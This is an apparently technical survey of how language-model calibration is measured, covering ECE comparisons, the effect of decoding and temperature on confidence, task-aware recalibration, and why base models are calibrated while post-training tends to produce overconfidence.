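A model's ECE can differ between two benchmarks even when each confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on both. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on both benchmarks, whether its confidence is 0.9 or 0.6. If 80 per cent of its answers on the first benchmark have a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.6, its ECE there is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If only 20 per cent of its answers on the second have a confidence of 0.9, its ECE there is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The first ECE is four times the second, although a correction fitted on either benchmark would work perfectly on the other.

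The Brier score has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues calculate the capability loss of a confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1, which contains no information. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, this loss is 0.21 on GPQA and 0.31 on the verified version of SimpleQA. The difference comes only from how the model's success rates are distributed on the two benchmarks.

Measured calibration also depends on how refusals are scored. If a model declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right with a confidence of 0.75, its overconfidence on the answered questions is 0. If the refusals count as wrong answers with the same confidence, its overconfidence is 0.15. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as errors. Models decline some kinds of question more than others, so counting refusals as errors can by itself create a difference in measured calibration between benchmarks.

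A fair comparison of two benchmarks should therefore hold these things fixed:

- the model version, the sampling settings and the style of answer, since a switch from single words to sentences changes both confidence and grading
- the source of confidence and its target, which may be one answer, the majority answer or the success rate
- the rules for grouping, grading and refusals, with the grader's error rates checked against human grades on each benchmark separately
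- the estimator and the number of answers, if necessary by drawing repeated samples from the larger benchmark that are as big as the smaller one

It should also report:

- accuracy, mean confidence and overconfidence on each benchmark, so that errors in opposite directions don't look alike
- accuracy at each level of confidence, with the number of answers there, which shows whether a confidence of 0.9 means the same on both
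- AUROC, to reveal a confidence that is calibrated only because it hardly varies
- an interval for each measure, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, which one can find by simulating outcomes from the model's own confidences

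## How decoding choices change confidence and its error

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Two researchers who ask the same model the same questions can measure different calibration if one always takes the most probable token and the other draws tokens at random. Depending on the procedure, decoding can change the answer, the confidence, or both.

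### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It doesn't change the model's probabilities, so letter probabilities and sequence probabilities can still serve as confidence. Every run gives the same answer, so agreement among samples is always 1 and can't be used to measure confidence.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.6 or "In" with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "In". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces an answer with sequence probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with "In" has 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step and returns the one with the highest sequence probability, so keeping two would avoid the mistake in this example. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search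 can therefore change both the answer and its sequence probability.

Contrastive search tries to avoid repetitive text. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, give the score that it computes for each of the most probable tokens:

score = (1 − α) × probability − α × greatest similarity to an earlier token

Similarity is measured between the model's internal activations, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 0.4, a token with probability 0.6 and similarity 0.9 scores 0, while one with probability 0.3 and similarity 0.2 scores 0.10 and is chosen. The answer then contains a token with half the probability of the greedy choice.

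The other two procedures draw tokens at random. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

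Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A small change in a token's probability can therefore cause a large change in agreement between samples. With p at 0.9 and two possible tokens, a leading token with probability 0.89 keeps that probability, but one with 0.91 reaches the cutoff alone and its probability becomes 1.

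| Procedure | Effect on the answer | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Always gives the same one | Sample agreement is always 1 |
| Temperature sampling | Often changes a single sample, sometimes the majority answer | Sample agreement tends to rise at low temperatures and fall at high ones |
| Top-p sampling | Removes rare answers | Sample agreement tends to rise |
| Beam search | Can change it | Sequence probability belongs to the new answer |
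| Contrastive search | Can change it | Sequence probability belongs to the new answer |
| Temperature fitted afterwards | None | Changes the number attached to the answer |

A model states its confidence as text, so decoding affects both the answer that the confidence refers to and the tokens chosen for the number.

### Two meanings of temperature

Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. On questions like this, the first answer is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the first probability becomes 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94, and the second becomes about 0.06. At a temperature of 2, the same calculation with square roots instead of squares gives about 0.67 and 0.33.

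| Temperature | Share of the first answer | Accuracy of the majority answer | Overconfidence of sample agreement | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.13 | 0.60 |

With enough samples, the majority answer and its accuracy are the same at every temperature. But the share of samples that give that answer, which is used as the model's confidence, falls as the temperature rises. A model calibrated at a temperature of 1 is therefore overconfident at lower temperatures and underconfident at higher ones. A single sampled answer does become less accurate as the temperature rises, because the software picks less likely answers more often.

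When the same answer can be worded or reached in several ways, temperature can also change the majority answer. Suppose the wrong answer has one version with probability 0.4, while the right answer has two versions with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1, the right answer leads by 0.6 to 0.4. At 0.5, it leads by only 0.53 to 0.47, and greedy decoding picks the wrong answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found a similar pattern. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but majority answers from many samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower.

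Using each developer's recommended settings doesn't make models comparable. Yang and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.7 and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.0 and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b. If all three gave the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the software applied the temperature before the top-p cut-off, expected sample agreement would be 0.91 for Olmo, 1.00 for Qwen and 0.80 for gpt-oss.

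A temperature fitted afterwards, like the constant that Jiang and colleagues used for temperature scaling, enters the same formula as a sampling temperature but changes only the confidences. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. This lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.80 without changing the chosen option. Sampling a long answer at 3.3 would produce improbable tokens so often that the text would probably become incoherent.

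Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) combine the two uses in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They note that earlier studies of semantic confidence tended to sample at a fixed temperature such as 0.5, which the worked example suggests will inflate agreement. They instead fitted one temperature on labelled answers and then sampled with it. They tried two ways of fitting it, both at the token level. One raised the probability of the tokens in the reference answers. The other did so only where the model's top token was right, and spread the probability more evenly where it was wrong.

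The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short questions, drew several answers to each and grouped them by meaning. A fitted temperature improved both calibration and discrimination compared with fixed temperatures. It also did better than a more flexible method that sets a separate temperature for every token. The researchers think that method adapted too closely to filler words. Earlier studies took the answer from a separate greedy run and the confidence from the samples, so the two could disagree. The researchers instead chose the answer from the sampled groups, which improved discrimination.

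No temperature can correct a model that is almost certain of a wrong answer without also disturbing everything else. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.999, a temperature of 2 only lowers it to 0.97. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) therefore argues that raising the temperature does little for calibration once the distribution has collapsed onto one answer. The paper supports this claim by argument rather than experiment, because a full test would have needed 685,000 more answers per temperature.

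*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) provides some indirect support. It had models draw values from a requested distribution, such as a uniform one, and the draws didn't match that distribution at any temperature from 0 to 10 or any top-p from 0.1 to 1. The experiment shows that flattening token probabilities need not produce the right distribution of answers, though it didn't measure calibration.

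### Why measured calibration often barely moves

Several studies have found that temperature changes calibration only slightly, mostly because they measured confidence by something other than agreement, which depends directly on temperature.

The clearest case is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which put 296 questions about future events to a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers drew ten answers per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As temperature rose, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 per cent. Accuracy and stated confidence stayed nearly flat up to about 1.6, and ECE remained between 0.11 and 0.15. If the researchers had used this share as the confidence instead, mean confidence would have dropped by 0.36 and calibration would have shifted greatly on the same answers.

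Yang and colleagues tested their three models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU at the recommended temperature, half of it and a quarter of it. They measured confidence as a number the model stated, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it could answer, or the output of a probe. All three measures used only the question, and the researchers left sample agreement out of the temperature test. Temperature therefore mainly affected the target, which was the model's success rate on each question.

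The average success rate on a dataset changed by at most about 0.012, but success rates on individual questions changed more. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the mean squared difference between success rates at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.25 was 0.021, or a typical change of 0.14. Random variation from sampling 100 answers per question can explain at most 0.005 of the 0.021. The worked example shows how success rates can change while their average stays the same. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another, halving the temperature moves the success rates to 0.94 and 0.06, and their mean is still 0.5. Confidence that matched both success rates before the change is then off by 0.14 on each question, which adds 0.02 to the capability loss.

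The paper concludes that its results are stable across temperatures, and the ranking of the confidence measures mostly stayed the same. In one case, however, the capability loss changed considerably. For stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.120 at the recommended temperature to 0.163 at half that temperature and 0.186 at a quarter, an increase of more than 50 per cent. On GSM8K, where the model nearly always succeeds, it rose only from 0.025 to 0.028. Changing the temperature can therefore change the apparent gap between two benchmarks. The test did not cover temperatures above the recommended ones.

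A clinical study is harder to reconcile with the worked example, because its confidence did come from repeated samples. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option medical questions. They calculated confidence from semantic entropy, which is zero when all ten sampled answers choose the same option and grows as the answers spread out. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, with top-p at 0.9, had little effect on the models' ranking or on overall calibration and discrimination. For a single token with a probability of 0.8, however, the formula predicts that the same temperature increase would lower agreement from 0.91 to 0.80.

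The difference likely has several causes. The models wrote long answers, some with step-by-step reasoning, and changes to thousands of token probabilities need not add up to the change that the formula gives for one token. The researchers also shuffled the options before each sample. A model biased towards whichever option is labelled A would therefore choose different answers across samples even at a temperature of 0, and temperature does not control that part of the disagreement. Finally, when a model is almost certain of an answer, a moderate change in temperature has little effect.

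The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model whose accuracy and calibration both declined at a temperature of 1.0 in Testoni and Calixto's study. Its accuracy was 0.767, compared with an average of about 0.83 across its results by specialty with greedy decoding. Its ECE was 0.119, the worst of the ten models, although in the main tests it had the lowest calibration error in about half of the specialties. The other reasoning model, s1.1-32B, kept an accuracy of 0.84, so the decline isn't a general property of reasoning models. The study tested only two temperatures, so it can't show where the decline began.

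*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) measured ECE at a range of temperatures for models that grade other models' answers. For most of them, ECE was highest at temperature 0 and lowest at about 0.7, and it began to rise again at higher temperatures. Sample agreement would be expected to produce this curve, because it is always 1 at temperature 0 and eventually drops too low as the temperature rises. There is no reason to expect the same best temperature on another task, because it depends on how overconfident the model's original probabilities were.

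### Ranking answers under different decoders

The broadest comparison of decoders, by Hashimoto and colleagues, examined how well confidence ranks outputs. They tested nine deterministic strategies, mainly on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, summarized news articles in one sentence, translated German to English, and wrote short Python programs. One confidence measure was the sequence probability, and the other was based on how evenly the model spread its probability over tokens.

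To compute their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, they discard outputs one by one, least confident first, and track the average quality of the rest. They then compare the result with that of discarding the worst outputs first. A score of 100 means that confidence ranks the outputs perfectly, and a negative score means that better outputs tend to have lower confidence. Unlike AUROC, the ratio also works for translations and summaries, which aren't simply right or wrong.

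The results for a version of Llama 3 8B trained on human preferences, with sequence probability as the confidence, show how much the best decoder depends on the task:

| Task and quality score | Greedy | Contrastive search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, ROUGE-L | 20.8 | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 15.2 | 16.4 | 38.3 |
| Translation, Comet | 82.3 | 84.9 | 48.1 |
| Programs, passed tests | −30.8 | −28.3 | −38.9 |
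| Average over all seven task scores | 23.6 | 24.0 | 14.0 |

Beam search was easily the best for summaries and by far the worst for translation. Contrastive search has a slightly better average, but that average includes three scores for translation and only one for trivia. On Zephyr, another of the models, contrastive search again led narrowly, with 31.4 against 30.4 for greedy decoding and 26.5 for beam search. For Llama 2, the paper reports averages of 21.6 for contrastive search and 21.0 for greedy decoding, but the individual scores in the same table average 24.5 and 24.6 respectively. The researchers also tuned contrastive search separately for each task and quality score, while greedy decoding has no settings to tune. A lead of less than one point is therefore weak evidence for switching decoders.

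Other strategies varied even more. Contrastive decoding, which compares the model with a smaller one and is a different method despite its name, scored 16.0 on trivia with Llama 2, against 63.0 for greedy decoding. On one translation score, it reached 50.4, against 19.0 for greedy decoding. Beam search gave the better ranking more often before Llama 3's preference training than after it. In a small extra test on Llama 2, temperature sampling and top-p sampling averaged 30.8 and 31.0, close to greedy decoding's 31.2.

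These results don't show which decoder has the lowest calibration error, because the prediction-rejection ratio, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences. With Llama 2 on trivia, greedy decoding scored 63.0 and contrastive search 63.7, a negligible difference. But the average negative logarithm of the sequence probability was 8.4 for greedy decoding and 17.4 for contrastive search. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.0002 and 0.00000003, so the typical confidence differs by a factor of several thousand, and neither is a plausible estimate of accuracy.

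The average was −1,721 for SLED, a method that alters the model's token scores to try to make answers more factual. Probabilities can't produce a negative value here, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive. Such scores can still rank answers, but calculating their ECE makes sense only after converting them into probabilities.

### Choosing the output with calibrated probabilities

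Calibration can also influence decoding. Suppose a judge model rates a text from 0 to 4 and, over 20 samples, chooses 4 twelve times, 3 five times and 2 three times. Greedy decoding or a majority vote would probably return 4. But suppose that in past data with ratings spread like this, the true rating was 4 only 20 per cent of the time, 3 half of the time and 2 the remaining 30 per cent. If the loss is the distance from the true rating, the average loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 for returning 4 and 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 for returning 3.

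Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, turn this into a general procedure:

1. Sample answers and convert each into an outcome that matters for the task, such as a rating, an option or a decision to abstain.
2. Correct the shares of the outcomes with a recalibration map fitted on labelled examples.
3. Return the outcome with the smallest expected loss under the corrected shares.

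They show that with a perfect map, no other rule based only on the sampled shares can have a lower average loss. Any such rule must treat all inputs with the same shares alike. A perfect map gives the true frequencies of the outcomes among those inputs, so the outcome with the smallest expected loss under these frequencies is the best choice for the whole group. A rule that uses other information, such as the model's activations, could still do better.

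In tests on four Gemma and Qwen models, the procedure nearly always matched or beat greedy decoding, beam search, contrastive search and ordinary sampling. With Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the average error in rating sentence similarity from 1.00 with greedy decoding to 0.65, and raised accuracy on MMLU from 80 to 90 per cent. On TriviaQA, where the model could answer or abstain, the gains were small or absent.

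Part of the improvement comes from having labelled examples, which the ordinary decoders don't use. Tomov and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-30B-A3B by using the same fitted map as a classifier that returns the most likely outcome and ignores the loss. When the model rated two qualities of a text at once, the error was 2.11 without recalibration, 1.37 with the classifier and 1.21 with the full procedure, so the classifier achieved most of the gain. When it rated one quality, the classifier left the error at 0.78, while the full procedure reduced it to 0.72. On MMLU the loss depends only on whether the option is right, so the two methods are identical.

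ECE poorly predicted how much a task would benefit. The researchers instead use task calibration error, the extra loss from acting on the raw shares rather than the corrected ones, which correlated strongly with the gains. Two examples show how the measures can differ. A model might give its top option a confidence of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. The ECE is 0.2, but correcting the confidence gains nothing because the top option is still the best choice. In the other example, a wrong answer loses a third of a point under the scoring scheme that Wei and colleagues discuss, so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.25. If the model's confidence is 0.30 and the true probability is 0.20, the ECE is only 0.10, but the model answers when it should abstain and loses 0.07 points each time on average.

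In the tests with the 0.25 threshold, the fitted map made the model much more cautious, so that it answered only if the raw share in favour of answering was above about 0.7. A map like this is specific to the task that supplied its labels, and Tomov and colleagues say that a single map won't improve all tasks at once. The procedure also needs a manageable list of possible outcomes, which ratings and multiple-choice questions have but open-ended essays don't.

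## Why pretrained models are calibrated on many tasks, and what post-training changes

Base models, trained only to predict the next token, often need no recalibration map. The first broad evidence for this came from multiple-choice questions with lettered answers.

### Lettered questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models from Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used MMLU, TruthfulQA, a reading test, a logic test and every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The prompt listed lettered options, and the probability the model assigned to each letter served as its confidence in that option. The largest model was well calibrated on all of these tests, even the logic test, which was hard for models of the time. Across the BIG-bench tasks, they saw no clear relation between a task's accuracy and its calibration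 error.

Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Calibration was usually good without any examples in the prompt, and five solved examples improved it further. Those examples came from the same test as the question, so the model had just seen what the task looks like.

Small changes to the options could undo this calibration. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and confidence in that option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't help. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the answers, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is right. Yet when the largest model was asked to make a similar judgment, whether a single proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was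 overconfident.

A model post-trained on human preferences looked very badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 to its answer probabilities largely corrected its calibration on three tests. The researchers warned that heavier post-training might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

### Why miscalibration costs training loss

Next-token training directly rewards good probabilities for single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It is less obvious why a base model should be calibrated on free-form answers, because no single token represents every answer that means "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation.

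The theory starts from a collapsing function, which groups answers with the same meaning into one class. For multiple-choice questions, the class can be the answer's letter, so the theory covers them as a special case.

The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its majority answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. One could multiply the probability of every wording in the majority class by 0.643 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Semantic confidence then falls to 0.6. Within the majority class, the wordings keep their relative probabilities, and so do all the wordings outside it. Only the part of the loss that depends on the class changes:

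before: −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The adjustment has lowered the average loss without teaching the model any new facts. More generally, let c be the confidence, a the accuracy at that confidence, and e^t the factor that multiplies the majority class. Then:

change in loss = ln(1 − c + c × e^t) − a × t

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a slightly negative t lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a slightly positive t lowers it. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no value of t lowers the loss.

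Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for all confidence levels together, a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with t depending only on the confidence, lowers its loss. They call the absence of any such improvement local loss optimality. It is a weak requirement that even an inaccurate model can meet. If a model's majority answers are right 30 per cent of the time and its confidence is always 0.3, no such adjustment will lower its loss.

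A more general version of the theorem covers imperfect calibration and implies that the best adjustment lowers the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. For an error of 0.1, that is at least 0.02 per question, but for an error of 0.01 it can be as little as 0.0002, so training may do little to correct errors that small.

### Why the model must be able to predict its own answer

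A language model can change the probability of a whole class only by changing the probabilities of tokens, one at a time. Suppose a model's first token is "The" with probability 0.5, "Paris" with 0.4 and "Rome" with 0.1, and 60 per cent of its answers that begin with "The" name Paris. Its semantic confidence in Paris is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, the model has to make both "Paris" and "The" less likely as first tokens, with a smaller reduction for "The".

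Nakkiran and colleagues derive the exact rule:

new token probability ∝ old token probability × [1 + (e^t − 1) × g]

Here g is the probability that the answer will be in the majority class if the model writes that token next. It is 1 for "Paris", 0.6 for "The" and 0 for "Rome". With e^t at 0.643 as before, the probabilities of these tokens become 0.34, 0.52 and 0.13. Applying the same rule to later tokens brings the total probability of answering Paris to 0.6.

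To use this rule, the model needs its overall confidence before it writes anything, because that determines t. It also needs g for each possible token. It only has to predict which answer it is likely to give, whether or not that answer is right. That seems easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a mathematics problem that takes ten steps, the model usually can't predict its answer before working through them.

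The argument has three links, and only one of them is fully proved:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to having no adjustment of this kind that lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a related result for neural networks |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit can compute them from the quantities above |

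The assumption in the middle row may explain why earlier neural networks behaved differently. Engineers who build image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even while the loss on new images rises. Language-model developers watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect their models to be better calibrated.

The proved equivalence also requires a suitable loss, such as the usual pretraining loss. Supervised fine-tuning qualifies because it uses the same loss on example answers, but reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, does not. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't cover models trained with rewards or answers that follow long reasoning, though these could still be calibrated.

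### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly synthetic competition mathematics. Each prompt included five examples. Prompts asked for either a word or short phrase, or a full sentence, and some prompts on the mathematics sets asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and measured calibration with smooth ECE at a fixed width of 0.05.

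Base models that answered concisely or in a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case, on all four datasets. The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much changes with reasoning and post-training:

| Version and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, concise | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
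| Post-trained, concise | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors of about 0.95 may reflect a problem with the format of the answers rather than true overconfidence. An error that large is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer in every sample and is almost always wrong. Other post-trained models had smaller errors, such as Mistral Large, whose errors ranged from 0.185 to 0.310 across the three styles.

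With step-by-step reasoning, base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, different runs often reached different answers, but the most common answer was almost always right. For example, if 60 per cent of the runs on every question are right, the most common answer is always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6.

Post-trained models were mostly overconfident. When they reasoned step by step, however, they were underconfident on GSM8K, though overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Both datasets consist of mathematics problems, but raising the models' confidence enough to correct it on GSM8K would make their overconfidence on OpenMathInstruct-2 worse.

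Model size had no clear effect on the semantic calibration of base models that answered directly, and even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. On the lettered multiple-choice questions of Kadavath and colleagues, however, larger models were better calibrated. One possible reason is that lettered questions also require a model to match each answer to its label, which small models may do badly.

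The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly. They attached a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each adapter on its model's own answers to GSM8K questions, right or wrong, so that it would give the model's final answer straight after the question. On 2,000 other questions, they measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's own. When the adapter predicted the model's answers well, the model was also well calibrated.

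Because this test doesn't require correct answers, it could indicate poor calibration on a new task before anyone has labelled it. But there were only 15 combinations of model and style. The badly calibrated ones were the five with step-by-step reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers, and other differences between the two could also produce it.

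### What post-training does

Rewarding correct answers can push a model's confidence too high. Suppose one answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right and another has 30 per cent, and the model earns 1 point for a correct answer. If it gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always gives the first answer, it earns 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of giving the first answer towards 1, although that answer's chance of being right stays at 0.7. The pretraining loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives the first answer with probability 0.7.

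*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers raised its average confidence on a 2024 mathematics competition from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration worsened. The variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer.

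Nakkiran and colleagues compared three stages of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the final version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This matches the theory, although the comparison covers only one family of models. In their preprint, they attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, but in their 2026 conference abstract they attribute it to instruction-tuning procedures in general. The comparison suggests that the kind of loss function matters more than whether the training data consist of instructions.

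Developers usually combine several kinds of post-training, and their chat models also use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU with and without the template. Average ECE over all the answer options was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from post-training itself. With the template, ECE reached 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the base versions of both had an ECE of about 0.06.

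In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The probability of "True" was 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the model's message, and a stated percentage was 0.18 higher. Presenting the model's answers as the user's reduced calibration error without retraining, though it didn't close the gap with the base models.

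Not every comparison favours base models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models on sorting users' requests into categories, with no examples in the prompt. The post-trained model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three, including two Qwen2.5 models whose ECE roughly halved. The study could only approximate confidence from the text of the answers. A bare instruction may also be an unfamiliar prompt for a base model, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only when the prompt reasonably resembles the pretraining data. Base models are still calibrated often enough that some researchers use them to correct their post-trained versions.

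### What this implies for transfer

If the theory is right, the same pressure to lower the loss calibrates a base model on each kind of question separately, so its calibration on mathematics doesn't transfer from trivia. The model can therefore be well calibrated on many tasks without having learned a general skill of judging its own answers.

Low loss over all the pretraining data doesn't quite guarantee calibration on each task. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.7, a model is right on 60 per cent of trivia questions and 80 per cent of mathematics questions, and that there are equal numbers of both. The model is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but off by 0.1 on each subject. Lowering its confidence on trivia and raising it on mathematics would reduce the loss, but the model can do this only if it can distinguish the two subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch an extension of their theorem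 that includes this condition. They consider the condition easy to meet on their four datasets, which look very different from one another.

The test questions must also resemble a sizeable part of the pretraining data, which is a harder condition. Strictly, the theorem applies only to the data on which the model has reached its low loss. Good calibration on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on, say, questions about a company's internal procedures, which rarely appear in pretraining data. The experiments cover only four datasets, two on mathematics and two on factual recall, so they don't show how close the resemblance must be.

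Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception, because a model that predicts text well will confidently repeat a misconception that most writers repeat. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they were shown the answer options. The two positions are compatible, because the theory doesn't require miscalibration on unusual questions, and choosing from a list that includes the true answer is a different task from writing an answer unaided.

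The theory also covers only the confidence in the majority answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers would require a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from its training data.

### Stated confidence after reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that reasoning harms semantic calibration. It compares six reasoning models, trained to write long working before they answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The paper reports that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

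That count is slightly too generous. In the full results, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen has an ECE of 0.105 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, against 0.094 for its non-reasoning counterpart, which makes a fourth exception. Two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have figures identical to three decimals on all six datasets, so they can't count as independent evidence. In most of the remaining comparisons, the reasoning model is still better calibrated, sometimes by a wide margin. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the chat model, with nearly the same accuracy.

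The two sets of findings are compatible because stated confidence and semantic confidence are different quantities. In the GSM8K example above, 60 per cent of the runs on each question are right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6 after every run, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated for single answers. Its semantic confidence is also 0.6, but that figure applies to the majority answer, which is always right, so it is too low by 0.4.

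Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the models write while reasoning, such as alternative answers and second thoughts. They had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA so that it led straight to the answer, and ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as without any reasoning. Cutting only the part where the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. Ordinary chat models improved too when the prompt included three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But making the reasoning models think for longer didn't reliably help.

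The calibration benefit of reasoning depends on how the model states its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a level, the reasoning model had a higher ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart in three of four pairs on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions from web searches. For the GLM pair, ECE was 0.306 with reasoning and 0.217 without. AUROC was still better with reasoning in all four pairs, so the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better even where they were further from the true accuracy.

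Better-calibrated stated confidence on one dataset also didn't guarantee good calibration on another. With the ten levels, the GLM reasoning model had an ECE of 0.029 on TriviaQA and 0.209 on NonambigQA. Its accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent, but its confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match.

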